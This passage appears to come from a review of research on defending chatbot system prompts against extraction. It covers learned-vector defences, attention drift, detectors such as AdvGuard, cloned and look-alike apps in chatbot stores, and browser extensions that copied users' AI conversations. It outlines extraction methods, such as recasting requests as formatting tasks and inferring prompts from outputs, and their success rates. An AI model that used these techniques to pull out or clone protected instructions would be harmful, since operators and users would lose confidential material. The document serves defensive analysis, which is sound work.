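| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with learned vectors inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |

The first four only add text, so an operator can use them with any rented model. They barely affect usefulness, but chatbots using them still leak heavily. Yang and colleagues think this is because the four were designed against older, more obvious attacks. An ordinary defensive instruction, tested separately, did about as well, with a leakage score of 6.14 and a usefulness score of 7.64. The published comparison has no undefended model, so it doesn't show how much that instruction helped.

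### Checking answers and removing the text

PromptKeeper checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the system prompt. It calculates the average probability the model assigned to the words of the answer and compares it with the usual range for harmless answers. If the average falls outside that range, PromptKeeper treats the answer as a leak and has the model write another.

This depends on harmless answers being fairly alike. In LeakBench they varied a lot because many of the tasks were open-ended, and PromptKeeper mistook too many harmless answers for leaks. Its leakage scores were much better on Llama 2 (2.58) and Mistral (2.53) than on Llama 3.1, but its usefulness scores with those two models fell to 3.99 and 4.45.

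PromptKeeper protected prompts better in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) than in LeakBench. On a Llama 3.2 model, the text that two automated attacks recovered had a similarity of only 0.14 and 0.22 to the real prompt, compared with 0.57 for Llama 3.1 in LeakBench. The two teams used different models and attacks, and may have calculated similarity differently. Nayan and colleagues also did not measure how much PromptKeeper reduced the model's usefulness, and that reduction was its main weakness in LeakBench.

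PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the prompt's text altogether, so the model has none to recite. A language model converts every token into a vector before processing it, and a program can search directly for vectors that make the model behave as the written prompt did. These vectors needn't correspond to any words. PromptObfuscation puts them where the prompt used to be, while SysVec adds them to the model's calculations at an intermediate layer.

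The program learns the vectors from a limited set of example questions, so it can lose rules that affect only a few answers, such as the pharmacy's rule about children's doses. If none of the examples concerns a child's dose, training doesn't penalize the program for losing that rule. Yang and colleagues trained PromptObfuscation on TruthfulQA, a general set of questions that the method's inventors had also used in their case study. An operator with a good set of questions about its own product might lose less, but it would still have to think of every situation the prompt covers.

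### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues then looked inside the models to find out why defensive instructions fail. When a model writes a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should contribute. For every earlier token *i*, it calculates a score ℓᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*, where the vector *q* represents what the model is looking for at this point, *k*ᵢ represents what token *i* offers, and *d* is the length of these vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

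*a*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

To compare the operator's prohibition with the attacker's message, they defined the defence attention ratio as

DAR = *A*_def / (*A*_def + *A*_adv).

*A*_def is the average weight on a token of the defensive instruction, and *A*_adv is the average weight on a token of the attack. A ratio of 0.5 means the two get equal weight per token, and a ratio near 0 means the prohibition gets almost no weight.

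Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attacks, which gave 200,000 cases for each model, and used GPT-4.1 to pick out the clear leaks and the clear refusals. On all three models, the ratio of attention on the prohibition to attention on the attack tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. The difference was already present at the first token of the answer. They call this shift "attention drift".

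They traced the difference through four stages of the calculation. The two groups' token vectors were about equally large at the start, and their *k* vectors differed only slightly. A clear gap appeared in the scores ℓᵢ, probably because the model is generating a reply to the user and the user's words are most relevant to that task. Softmax then made the gap much larger.

For example, suppose one token of the prohibition scores 10 and one token of the attack scores 11. Softmax gives them weights of 27% and 73%, because each extra point multiplies the weight by about 2.7. Weights proportional to the scores would be 48% and 52%. If the attack token scored 12, softmax would give 12% and 88%.

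The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured are much smaller than in this example. Most tokens had negative scores, which softmax shrinks towards zero, so the researchers concentrated on the few with scores of zero or above. In their approximation, the ratio of the weight on an average attack token to the weight on an average defence token is

(ρ_A / ρ_D) · exp(μ_A − μ_D),

where ρ is the share of a group's tokens with non-negative scores and μ is the mean of those scores. For successful attacks on Llama 3.1, the attack tokens had ρ = 3.583% and μ = 0.727, and the defence tokens had 3.314% and 0.631. The formula gives 1.08 × 1.10, or about 1.19, which corresponds to a DAR of 0.46. For Mistral it gives about 1.64, or a DAR of 0.38.

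So the published averages explain a mild tilt towards the attack, but not Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 example, in which the prohibition gets almost no attention. A few tokens with very high scores could account for the difference, since softmax gives disproportionate weight to high scores and an average would hide them, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### Whether drift causes the leaks

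In their introduction, Yang and colleagues call attention drift a root cause of leaks. Later they say only that the two are correlated, which is all their comparison of leaks with refusals supports. They sorted the cases by outcome, so the decision to refuse may have produced the attention pattern. For example, if a prohibition includes a sentence for the model to refuse with, a model about to copy that sentence will attend to it heavily.

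The effect at the first token shows that drift isn't just a result of the model having already begun to recite the prompt. But the evidence is inconclusive, because the ratio comes from the last of each model's 32 layers, and the earlier layers may already have largely determined whether the answer will be a refusal.

Stronger evidence would come from changing the attention and seeing whether leaks become rarer. The researchers' own defence, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), does roughly this. AREA keeps the written system prompt and the defensive instruction, and inserts a few learned vectors, eight by default, between the instruction and the user's message. A program trains these vectors for three goals:

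- When the model writes the first token of an answer, it should give the defensive instruction more attention than the user's message. The program penalises −log(*A*_def / *A*_usr), where *A*_usr is the average weight on the user's tokens.
- In response to an attack, the model should write the refusal sentence that the defensive instruction specifies.
- In response to a harmless question, the model should assign nearly the same probabilities to each next token as it would without the defence.

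To test the parts separately, Yang and colleagues trained versions of the defence on Llama 3.1 with one goal missing. Without the attention goal, more of the prompt leaked, and the model sometimes refused at first but followed the attacker's instructions later in the same answer. Giving the attention goal more weight in training reduced leakage, while adding random, untrained vectors had almost no effect.

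This is reasonable evidence that attention contributes to the leaks. But removing the refusal goal did slightly more damage than removing the attention goal, so attention is not the whole explanation. The learned vectors can also affect the model in ways besides moving attention to the prohibition. A cleaner experiment would alter only those attention weights and count the leaks.

### How well AREA works

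AREA can be a good defence even if the theory behind it is incomplete. Each cell below gives the leakage score, then the usefulness score.

| Model | Defensive instruction alone | SysVec | AREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.73 / 7.29 | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.57 / 6.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.14 / 7.64 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.40 / 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.76 / 6.64 | 1.95 / 4.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec but kept most of the usefulness that SysVec lost. Because AREA keeps the system prompt, it doesn't have to relearn what the prompt does. Training AREA took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 12 to 30 minutes for SysVec and 31 to 39 for PromptObfuscation. AREA used only 200 general questions and 20 attack messages.

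Yang and colleagues also tried AREA on three agents built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One played a character, one followed a long set of rules, and one searched a knowledge base. AREA reduced leakage on all three, and they worked about as well as before. PromptObfuscation preserved the performance of only the character agent, and it substantially damaged that of the agent with many rules.

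Keeping the text also means a good enough attack can still extract it. The researchers had a language model rewrite attack messages over 100 rounds, sending five per round and using the chatbot's visible replies as feedback. AREA kept leakage low, though it rose slightly over time. But when the researchers compared the same replies with the real prompt, the closest match reached a similarity of about 0.67 after 90 rounds. That is close to the 0.68 that Llama 3.1 averaged on LeakBench with only a defensive instruction. Most of the leaked text paraphrased the prompt.

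Yang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because a real attacker can't compare replies with a prompt he hasn't seen. But he still has the replies, so he could build a clone from each promising one and keep the clone that behaves most like the original. Wei and Xue compared clones of custom GPTs with the originals in a similar way. Training AREA with less weight on usefulness restored some of the protection.

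The pharmacy couldn't install AREA itself, because it rents its model and can normally send it only text. Yang and colleagues designed AREA for the AI company or the platform, which would have to install it. A text version is possible, since they converted the learned vectors into ordinary tokens for the Qwen3 agents, whose software accepted nothing else. But finding the vectors still requires access to the model's weights.

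### Why the attack papers disagree about prohibitions

Most operators are therefore left with written instructions, and the studies of attacks seem to disagree about how much these help. Li and colleagues found that adding a prohibition to system prompts on GPT-4o greatly weakened ExtraHerO, their attack that recovers a prompt part by part. Zheng and colleagues found that adding one on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did little to weaken JustAsk, their agent that chooses among types of question. They also wrote a longer, attack-aware defence that described JustAsk's types of question and how to respond to them.

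| Attack | Defence | Measure, out of 100 | Without | With | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | Prohibition | Keywords recovered | 49.9 | 14.6 | −71% |
| ExtraHerO | Prohibition | Semantic similarity | 81.4 | 72.6 | −11% |
| JustAsk | Prohibition | Semantic similarity | 71.9 | 67.6 | −6% |
| JustAsk | Attack-aware instructions | Semantic similarity | 71.9 | 58.7 | −18% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. On semantic similarity, ExtraHerO's loss of 11% lies between JustAsk's two results. The large effect appears only in the keyword count, which Zheng and colleagues did not report. A recovered text can resemble the original but lack most of its specific rules, as with the pharmacy's missing rules on doses and refunds. JustAsk may therefore have lost more than 18% of what a copier would want.

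The figures still aren't good news for operators. Li and colleagues had not designed ExtraHerO to get around a defence, and they expected it to do worse against one. An attacker who knows about the prohibition can adapt to it. The attack-aware defence was designed with advance knowledge of JustAsk's methods, which a real operator wouldn't have. ExtraHerO's undefended score in this test is also well above the 30.9 it averaged over all 150 of Li and colleagues' prompts, so they probably used a different selection.

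Some attacks did slightly better with the prohibition in place. In Li and colleagues' tests, two weak attacks that guess the prompt from the chatbot's description of itself made small gains, although the paper says all the attacks largely degraded. One of the two rose from 5.4% of keywords to 7.4%, and the other from 1.1% to 1.8%. These attacks don't ask for the prompt, so the chatbot has nothing to refuse. JustAsk's similarity on Claude Opus 4.5 also rose with the plain prohibition, from 0.600 to 0.616, though such a small change may be chance.

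Better wording can help considerably on some models. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) selected 46 system prompts that seven models had all protected against direct requests, then presented the same request as a formatting task. When asked for structured data formats, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 74% of cases and Llama 3 8B in 96%, so an operator who had tested only direct requests would have wrongly thought both were safe.

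Next, Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each prohibition as a list of explicit rules. The rules covered partial and indirect disclosure and put secrecy ahead of any user request. Leakage fell to 11% on Gemini, but only to 76% on Llama and 67% on GPT-4.1 mini (from 98%). The same reasoning model also judged whether an answer leaked, counting any fragment or paraphrase as a leak. They did not test whether the rewritten prompts made the chatbots refuse honest requests for a table or a list.

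Repeating the prohibition gives similarly uneven results. Nayan and colleagues placed protective instructions before and after the user's message and tested them with the PLeak attack. The share of prompts recovered exactly fell from 92% to 52% on Llama 3.2, but only from 95% to 90% on Qwen 2.5. A written prohibition usually helps, but an operator can't tell how much without attacking its own chatbot.

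### Detecting the questions

An operator can also try to recognise extraction attempts before they reach the model. General prompt-injection detectors don't do this well. One, DataSentinel, caught only 38.3% of the attack messages in LeakBench. It looks for text meant to divert the model from its task, and a polite request to repeat something often contains none.

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for patterns across a whole session. It works in three stages.

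1. A small classifier scores each message by itself and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if they are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing group of linked messages. A statistical test picks out groups whose total similarity is unusually high.
3. A neural network examines how the messages in such a group are linked, to distinguish an attack from, say, someone repeatedly revising a letter. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

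In streams where about one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless messages. It added about 33 milliseconds per message. With AdvGuard in front of four models, PLeak and an attack called LeakAgent recovered at most 1% of the prompts exactly, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence.

These results probably overstate how well the defence would work against a careful attacker. Its second and third stages begin only once a group contains 30 messages, and many successful extractions took far fewer. PLeak, for example, sent four to each app. In the tests, Nayan and colleagues sent the protected chatbot every candidate that an attack generated, including those a real attacker would try on their own stand-in model.

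AdvGuard can use only its first stage against such short attacks. In one test, that stage alone caught at least 95% of the attacks from each of five collections. In another, which used ordinary conversations as the harmless traffic, it caught 69%. An attacker can also split the questions among several accounts, which AdvGuard doesn't link.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in the tests, because real attacks are much rarer than one message in ten. Suppose the pharmacy gets 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks. If AdvGuard catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 honest messages a day. Instead of blocking messages, the pharmacy might do better to slow flagged sessions down or have someone review them.

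### Small and older models

LeakBench's three main models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Nayan and colleagues also used small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019. Larger models follow instructions better, but this could increase their compliance with the attacker's request as much as with the operator's prohibition, so the effect on leaks is hard to predict.

Yang and colleagues tested AREA on four other models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. AREA still had the best balance of the three defences they compared, and its usefulness improved with model size. They did not repeat the attention analysis on commercial frontier models, which would require access to the weights. It is unknown whether attention drift explains leaks in those models.

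Zheng and colleagues tested prohibitions on much newer models. Serpa and colleagues' test with planted codes included some that are newer still, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. But their overall leak rate of 82% is an average that also covers models as small as Gemma 3 4B. It is weak evidence about the newest models, or about attacks other than the one they used.

### Keeping secrets and permissions out of the prompt

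A defence that works well for instructions may still be inadequate for a password, because one successful attempt is enough to steal it. If a defence stops 99% of extraction attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but no defence described here reduced leakage to zero in every test.

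Keeping the password on the server, as the pharmacy does, avoids this risk without making the chatbot less useful. SysVec makes the chatbot much less useful and still leaves the password somewhere in the model's calculations.

Another reason to follow OWASP's advice to enforce permissions in ordinary code is that a user may get the model to break a rule the user has never seen. Yang and colleagues cite CVE-2024-5184, a recorded flaw in an email assistant that let carefully written messages expose its system prompt and also bypass the controls on what it was allowed to do. If the pharmacy's refund limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt, keeping that sentence secret won't stop a customer from talking the bot into a larger refund.

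A defence like AREA is most useful for instructions that have to stay in the prompt, where a partial leak is a commercial loss but doesn't give anyone access to the database.

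## Copied and look-alike chatbots in app stores

A chatbot's developer loses business when somebody builds a rival bot from the leaked text. Chatbot stores are an easy place to offer one, because anyone can publish there and users come looking for new chatbots. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for clones and squatting apps among 785,129 apps on six stores: the GPT Store, Poe, Coze, FlowGPT, Cici and Character.AI. A squatting app is one published under a name easily mistaken for that of a known app.

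### From a recovered prompt to a published clone

Much of what a copier needs is already public. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports on public data from 755,297 custom GPTs, collected from March to October 2024. The data included each GPT's name, description, sample questions and built-in tools, and the full configuration of any outside service it called. It also had a field for the system prompt, but only the builder could see its contents.

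A copier who has extracted the prompt can fill in the same form as the original builder by pasting in the prompt, copying the public text, switching on the same tools and uploading any files they have obtained. Wei and Xue used this method to build clones that answered much like the originals. Among the GPTs that GPTracker did not judge misused, 23.8% had uploaded files and 2.6% called an outside service. At least 73% therefore had neither and consisted of little more than the prompt and a few settings.

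Users choosing between a chatbot and its copy can't see either system prompt. They see the name and description, which the copier can duplicate exactly because the stores allow several apps to share a name. They also see the builder's name, the ratings, the number of conversations and sometimes a web address. The address is the best clue because OpenAI requires builders to prove they own it. A copier can't display the original builder's address but could register a similar one.

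The other clues are weaker. Only about 5% of ordinary builders had linked a LinkedIn account, compared with 8% of those whose GPTs were judged misused. Ratings are often missing too. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of 6,233 medical custom GPTs, found that 91% had no ratings and 86% had fewer than 100 conversations, so a new clone looks much like a legitimate app that nobody has tried yet.

OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations with their GPTs, which limits what a copier can steal through a clone in OpenAI's store. To collect what users type, the copier has to connect the clone to an outside service or persuade users to visit a website. A copier who runs the clone on their own site or in a malicious browser extension can collect this text directly.

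### Generating look-alike names

Xie and colleagues adapted a tool for finding imitations of mobile apps. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked custom GPTs in an independent directory, changed each name in 14 ways, and looked for the altered names among the GPT Store's apps. The other stores had no comparable ranking. The examples below are variations on DALL·E, the name of OpenAI's image generator.

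| Change to the name | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange its parts | E·DALL | 3,294 |
| Add a word | DALL·E pro | 1,150 |
| Delete punctuation | DALLE | 584 |
| Change capitals | Dall·E | 458 |
| Replace a vowel | DELL·E | 98 |
| Delete a vowel | DLL·E | 93 |
| Add a symbol | DALL·E+ | 56 |
| Delete a doubled letter | DAL·E | 30 |
| Add other characters | DALL·E1 | 28 |
| Replace punctuation | DALL-E | 26 |
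| Use a common misspelling | DA11·E | 7 |
| Insert a vowel | DAALL·E | 5 |
| Add an emoji | DALL·E and a small picture | 5 |
| Repeat a doubled letter | DALLL·E | 0 |

Xie and colleagues report 5,187 squatting apps. The matches in the table add up to a higher total, 5,834, probably because some names fit more than one pattern. Another 6,094 apps had exactly the same name as one of the top 1,000.

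Many of these builders may never have heard of the app whose name they appear to have copied. The most duplicated names were "Prompt Engineer", shared by 214 other apps, and "Translator", shared by 154. Somebody who builds a translation bot may well call it Translator. Rearranged names, the largest group, are also weak evidence of copying, because two people describing the same function will often use the same words in a different order.

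The researchers removed the commonplace names by hand, which left 654 of the top 1,000 apps and 2,871 look-alikes. 2,871 is a better estimate of squatting than 5,187. The evidence is stronger when more than the name matches. For example, one builder had an app called "LOGO", and another had "LOGO+" with an identical description.

### Comparing descriptions and system prompts

To find clones, the researchers first looked for identical descriptions and identical system prompts. They then used two methods to find prompts that someone might have copied and edited.

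The first uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

The tool flagged pairs of prompts that had a similarity score of at least 0.95 but were not identical. Suppose Fern, the pharmacy's bot, has a system prompt of 1,000 characters, and a copier changes the name to Ivy in the one place it appears. That takes three substitutions and one deletion, so the similarity is 1 − 4/1,000 = 0.996 and the tool flags the pair. If the copier also rewrites a sentence, which takes 60 more edits, the score drops to 0.936 and the tool misses the copy.

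The second method can catch rewording. The tool uses the language model BERT to score how similar each pair of prompts is in meaning, and flags pairs that score above 0.95. In one real example, three apps had nearly the same short text about selling expensive shirts, and two of them contained the misplaced word "fasten". Edit distance linked only those two, while BERT linked all three. However, the researchers used BERT only on prompts of 50 to 512 characters, so it would not have examined Ivy's prompt or most prompts that took their builders much work.

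In the last two columns, the second number is how many prompts the researchers could compare.

| Store | Apps | Identical descriptions | Identical prompts | Nearly identical prompts | Prompts with similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 662,294 | 7,570 | 36 | 22 of 10,358 | 92 of 1,930 |
| FlowGPT | 34,271 | 944 | 784 | 1,396 of 23,906 | 1,705 of 5,129 |
| Poe | 16,544 | 210 | 185 | 188 of 5,177 | 258 of 3,092 |
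| Coze | 51,912 | 0 | 33 | 23 of 1,429 | 8 of 960 |
| Cici | 13,060 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Character.AI | 7,048 | 40 | 20 | 13 of 1,674 | 50 of 937 |

Cloning may have been more common on the GPT Store than the 36 identical prompts suggest, because the researchers had system prompts of at least 50 characters for only 1.6% of its apps, compared with 70% on FlowGPT. Among the prompts they could compare, FlowGPT still had far more matches.

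*LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 13,325 clones, which is probably too high as a count of separate apps. An earlier version reported 9,575, apparently counting exact matches only. Adding the 1,637 apps from the edit-distance search and the 2,113 from BERT to that figure gives exactly 13,325, so the total seems to count apps more than once if several methods found them. Most of the total comes from identical descriptions, which anyone can copy from a public page. At most 4,808 of the matches involve system prompts, which a copier might have had to extract.

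### What similarity cannot show

The tool counts both apps as clones if they share a prompt, even though one may be the original. The 1,637 apps with nearly identical prompts fell into 557 groups, so if each group contains one original, at most 1,080 are copies. The most popular app in the clone count had 27.5 million conversations, and may well be an app that others copied. Two others with nearly identical prompts and different creators had about 13 million and 4.2 million conversations. The study's evidence isn't enough to tell which of the two came first, or whether both builders started from the same published template.

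Publication dates would help show who wrote a prompt, but they wouldn't prove it. The first person to publish the prompt in a store may have copied it from somebody's website, and its author may have uploaded it later.

Matching text also doesn't prove that anyone acted without permission. One builder can publish the same bot in several stores, and the researchers could recognise this only when the builder used the same name in each. Some builders also mass-produce apps. *Do No Harm?* found one who had published 690 medical GPTs, 11% of those in the study. If such a builder reuses a description, the tool counts the apps as clones even though nobody has stolen anything.

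An odd detail is better evidence. The word "fasten" makes no sense in the text about shirts, so two people are unlikely to have put it there independently. Its appearance in both texts suggests that one came from the other or that they had a common source, but doesn't identify the author. To establish copying, an owner would also need to know what prompt a suspected clone is running, which requires a different kind of test.

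The strongest candidates for deliberate impersonation are 227 apps, under 2% of the clone count, that closely matched another app in name, description and system prompt. However, builders did believe that others were copying them. On OpenAI's forum, the researchers found complaints about people who copied and pasted other builders' apps, and one user wrote that "serious developers are moving away from the ChatGPT ecosystem".

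### How the look-alikes and clones behaved

The researchers checked random samples by hand and judged 17 of 358 squatting apps (4.7%) and 68 of 370 clones (18.4%) to be malicious. Among the squatting apps, about 11 seemed to mislead users and six posed a risk of recording private data.

Most of the clones classed as malicious broke content rules and did not try to defraud users. Fifty-seven steered users towards sexual, violent or illegal content, and seven encouraged them to break the store's rules. Three made fraudulent promises, such as an automated system with a "high win rate", and one linked to an unknown website. The study's summary also mentions malware and aggressive advertising, but neither appears in this breakdown.

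These shares may not be reliable. The 2024 version classed apps with similar prompts as squatting and only exact matches as clones, and it reported harmful behaviour in 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones. The published version counts both groups as clones. The earlier shares imply that about 9% of the combined group would be harmful, but the published version reports about twice that. The researchers may have changed their standards or drawn the sample differently.

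They also did not check a sample of ordinary apps for comparison. The clones on FlowGPT would be no worse than the rest if 18% of all apps there steered users towards sexual or violent content.

### Deception compared with other misuse

The GPTracker researchers looked for harmful apps, whether or not they resembled others. Every two weeks, their program searched the GPT Store for 10,000 common English words and saved the public data of each custom GPT it found. A language model rated each GPT's name, description and sample questions against OpenAI's rules, and two researchers reviewed the 3,166 with the highest ratings. They agreed that 2,051 were misused, or 0.27% of all the GPTs collected.

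| Kind of misuse | Custom GPTs |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 |
| Fraud | 544 |
| Economic harm, such as gambling | 338 |
| Pornography | 174 |
| Physical harm | 156 |
| Malware | 148 |
| Hate speech | 123 |
| Privacy violation | 50 |
| Political lobbying | 26 |
| Government decisions | 8 |

A GPT could belong to more than one category. Fraud came second, but its most common keywords concern making AI-written text undetectable. Such a GPT helps its user deceive a teacher or an editor, unlike a clone, which deceives its own user. The list has no category for impersonating another app, so it can't be used to estimate how common clones were. A clone of the pharmacy's bot would probably have passed this review, because its description would be as harmless as the original's.

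A second search came closer to finding apps that deceive their users. The researchers checked 26,275 web domains in the GPTs' public data with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it as malicious. They found 50 such domains on 446 custom GPTs, most of which posed as legitimate services.

One builder made 21 GPTs with names related to subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency. Their descriptions promised high profits and used arrows to point users to a web address that the scanners classified as harmless. That address forwarded visitors to a site suspected of phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money. Another builder displayed a suspected malware site on 80 GPTs, including a coding assistant and a logo maker. GPTs connected to that site had about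 139,000 interactions.

These builders needed only a plausible description and a link, so they had no reason to steal anyone's prompt. In this kind of fraud, cloning helps mainly by attracting users who already trust a particular name.

### How stores find and remove apps

OpenAI used automated checks, human review and user reports to find apps that broke its rules, but many got through. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) also found such apps still publicly available. After the GPTracker researchers sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs on September 11, 2024, 1,316 were gone two weeks later. Five builders published new misused GPTs after OpenAI had removed their old ones, including one who only dropped the word "JAILBROKEN" from the name.

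Xie and colleagues recommend that stores check each new app for similarity to existing ones. A store could do this far better than they did, because it has every app's system prompt and upload date. It would still have to ask the builders whether a copy was permitted, and it couldn't find copies of apps from outside the store. Reporting a copy is harder for a builder, who can't see the other app's prompt.

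### Inferring a prompt from its outputs

A copier can also avoid such checks by writing a new prompt that produces similar answers. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that infers a prompt from as little as one example of its input and output. Its first targets were prompts for sale on PromptBase, a marketplace where buyers see an example before they pay. Prompt extraction is impossible there because a listing has no chatbot to question.

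The program works in four steps.

1. It practises on about 50 public prompts of the same kind, such as advertisements. A language model guesses each prompt from one example, and the program compares what the guess and the real prompt produce.
2. It notes which features the guesses tend to miss, such as tone or structure.
3. It has the model describe those features in the target's example and write a prompt that includes them.
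4. It removes words that came from the example's input and not from the prompt.

The last step matters because someone copying a chatbot wants a prompt that works for other inputs. In one case, the real prompt was an instruction to write lively advertising copy for any product, and the example was a mobile phone. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt, it wrote an instruction to advertise a high-end smartphone, which would be useless for advertising laptops.

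PRSA tested its prompt-inference program on 360 purchased prompts. An attempt counted as a success if the inferred prompt's outputs were close enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure. The program succeeded with 31.7% of the prompts written for GPT-3.5 and 46.1% of those for GPT-4, compared with 8.3% and 17.8% for the best earlier methods. Each success cost at most about an eighth of the average price of a prompt.

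PRSA succeeded against 52% of 100 popular custom GPTs that claimed to have defensive instructions, compared with 31% for PLeak's computed queries. Defensive instructions do little against PRSA because a chatbot can refuse to discuss its prompt and still reveal much of it through its ordinary answers.

According to an appendix, however, PRSA may also ask a custom GPT to describe itself, rather than relying only on its ordinary answers. This is probably how PRSA got its most striking result, a hidden joke in a popular GPT called Math, since an ordinary maths answer would be unlikely to reveal it. Typing the number 4 in calculator mode starts a story told in pictures made of text characters.

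PRSA produces a prompt, but somebody still has to create the app, supply its files and services, and publish it. The researchers did this themselves for Math and a travel planner, with the developers' permission. PRSA also can't infer a rule that the example doesn't show. For instance, it couldn't infer Fern's rule about children's doses from an answer about hay fever spray.

PRSA may also do worse on other prompts. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025) found that existing methods performed poorly on prompts written by real users. An improved method raised output similarity from 0.323 to 0.440 on METEOR, a measure of matching words that runs from 0 to 1. The study's summary doesn't name the existing methods it tested, so the finding is a reason for caution about PRSA but doesn't directly contradict its results.

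When PRSA succeeds, a store would have trouble noticing the copy. On PromptBase, PRSA's prompts had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.7 to the originals, far below the 0.95 at which Xie and colleagues flagged a clone, though the two studies used different models to measure similarity. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a prompt's owner can look for in a copy's answers, did not survive the rewriting either. They worked better for image generators in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (2026), where a watermark remained detectable even after the images were changed.

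## Browser extensions that copied the AITOPIA assistant

The publisher of a browser extension can collect users' chatbot conversations, whereas OpenAI hides conversations from people who build clones in its store. An extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser such as Chrome, and many extensions can read every page the user opens. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, published in December 2025, describes two Chrome extensions that imitated a chat assistant from a company called AITOPIA. They worked as advertised, but they also sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to the publisher's server.

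### What the original did and what the copies added

AITOPIA's genuine extension adds a sidebar to any website, where the user can chat with models from several companies. It saves only the chats held in this sidebar, and AITOPIA discloses in its privacy policy that it stores them on its servers.

The two copies were "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", which had about 600,000 users, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", which had about 300,000. Both offered the same sidebar as AITOPIA's extension, and OX Security concluded from their code, descriptions and behaviour that they were modified versions of it.

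A typing error in AITOPIA's store listing supports this. The listing, the Chrome Web Store's *ChatGPT Sidebar & GPT-4o, o1, Claude, Deepseek with AI Agents*, advertises the OpenAI models "o1-mini and 01-preview", with a zero instead of the letter "o" in the second name. An earlier listing of the larger copy, the Chrome Web Store's *Chat GPT for Chrome with Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek R1*, names the same two models with the same error. Like the misplaced "fasten" in the prompts about shirts, the shared error is unlikely to be a coincidence.

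The publisher of the smaller copy may not have stolen the sidebar. According to Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026), he used AITOPIA's white-label kit, software that a company supplies for others to sell under their own brand. The code and wording that OX Security found would fit either theft or use of the kit. But AITOPIA's own extension did not collect conversations from ChatGPT's website, so the publisher must have added that feature.

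### How the copies collected conversations

OX Security traced the added code through four steps.

1. After installation, the extension asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data".
2. If the user agreed, it gave her a unique identifier and began recording the address of every page she opened.
3. When an address contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek", it found the conversation in the page and copied both the questions and the answers.
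4. It stored everything on her computer and sent the new material to the publisher's server every 30 minutes.

The request for consent was misleading because a conversation is not analytics data, and it isn't anonymous if the user mentions her name or employer. The identifier also linked all the uploads from one user. The publisher of the larger copy stated in its privacy policy that it collected no personal information and that all data stayed in the browser.

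Microsoft investigated the extensions for its Defender security service and found that updates turned data collection back on for users who had declined it.

Microsoft describes the stolen text as excerpts of chats, while OX Security describes complete conversations. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) supports OX Security's description. G DATA analysts decoded an upload from the larger copy and found the conversation, its identifier and the time. The code waited until ChatGPT had finished an answer before copying it.

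### Google's badge, the removal and the return

Google had given the larger copy a "Featured" badge, which, according to the store, means that an extension follows recommended practices. Featured extensions also appear above others in the store's search results, so the badge made the copy look safe and brought it more users.

OX Security reported both extensions to Google on December 29, 2025, and by the next day Google had replied that it was reviewing them. When The Hacker News (2026) covered them, the badge was gone but both extensions were still available. Google removed the smaller one on January 14, according to Netskope, so people could install it for 16 days after the report. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* confirms that the larger one disappeared too.

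Both extensions returned to the Chrome Web Store. The publisher relisted the smaller copy within two weeks of its removal, and later versions no longer contained the code that stole conversations. On July 31, 2026, he released an update with 21 new lines of code that opened an advertising link in a new tab every time the extension updated, presumably to earn him a commission. This was less harmful than stealing conversations, but Chrome installs updates automatically, so the publisher could have delivered something worse the same way. Netskope found the extension still in the store on August 25, with 200,000 users. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* reports that the listing falsely named "DeepSeek AI" as the developer.

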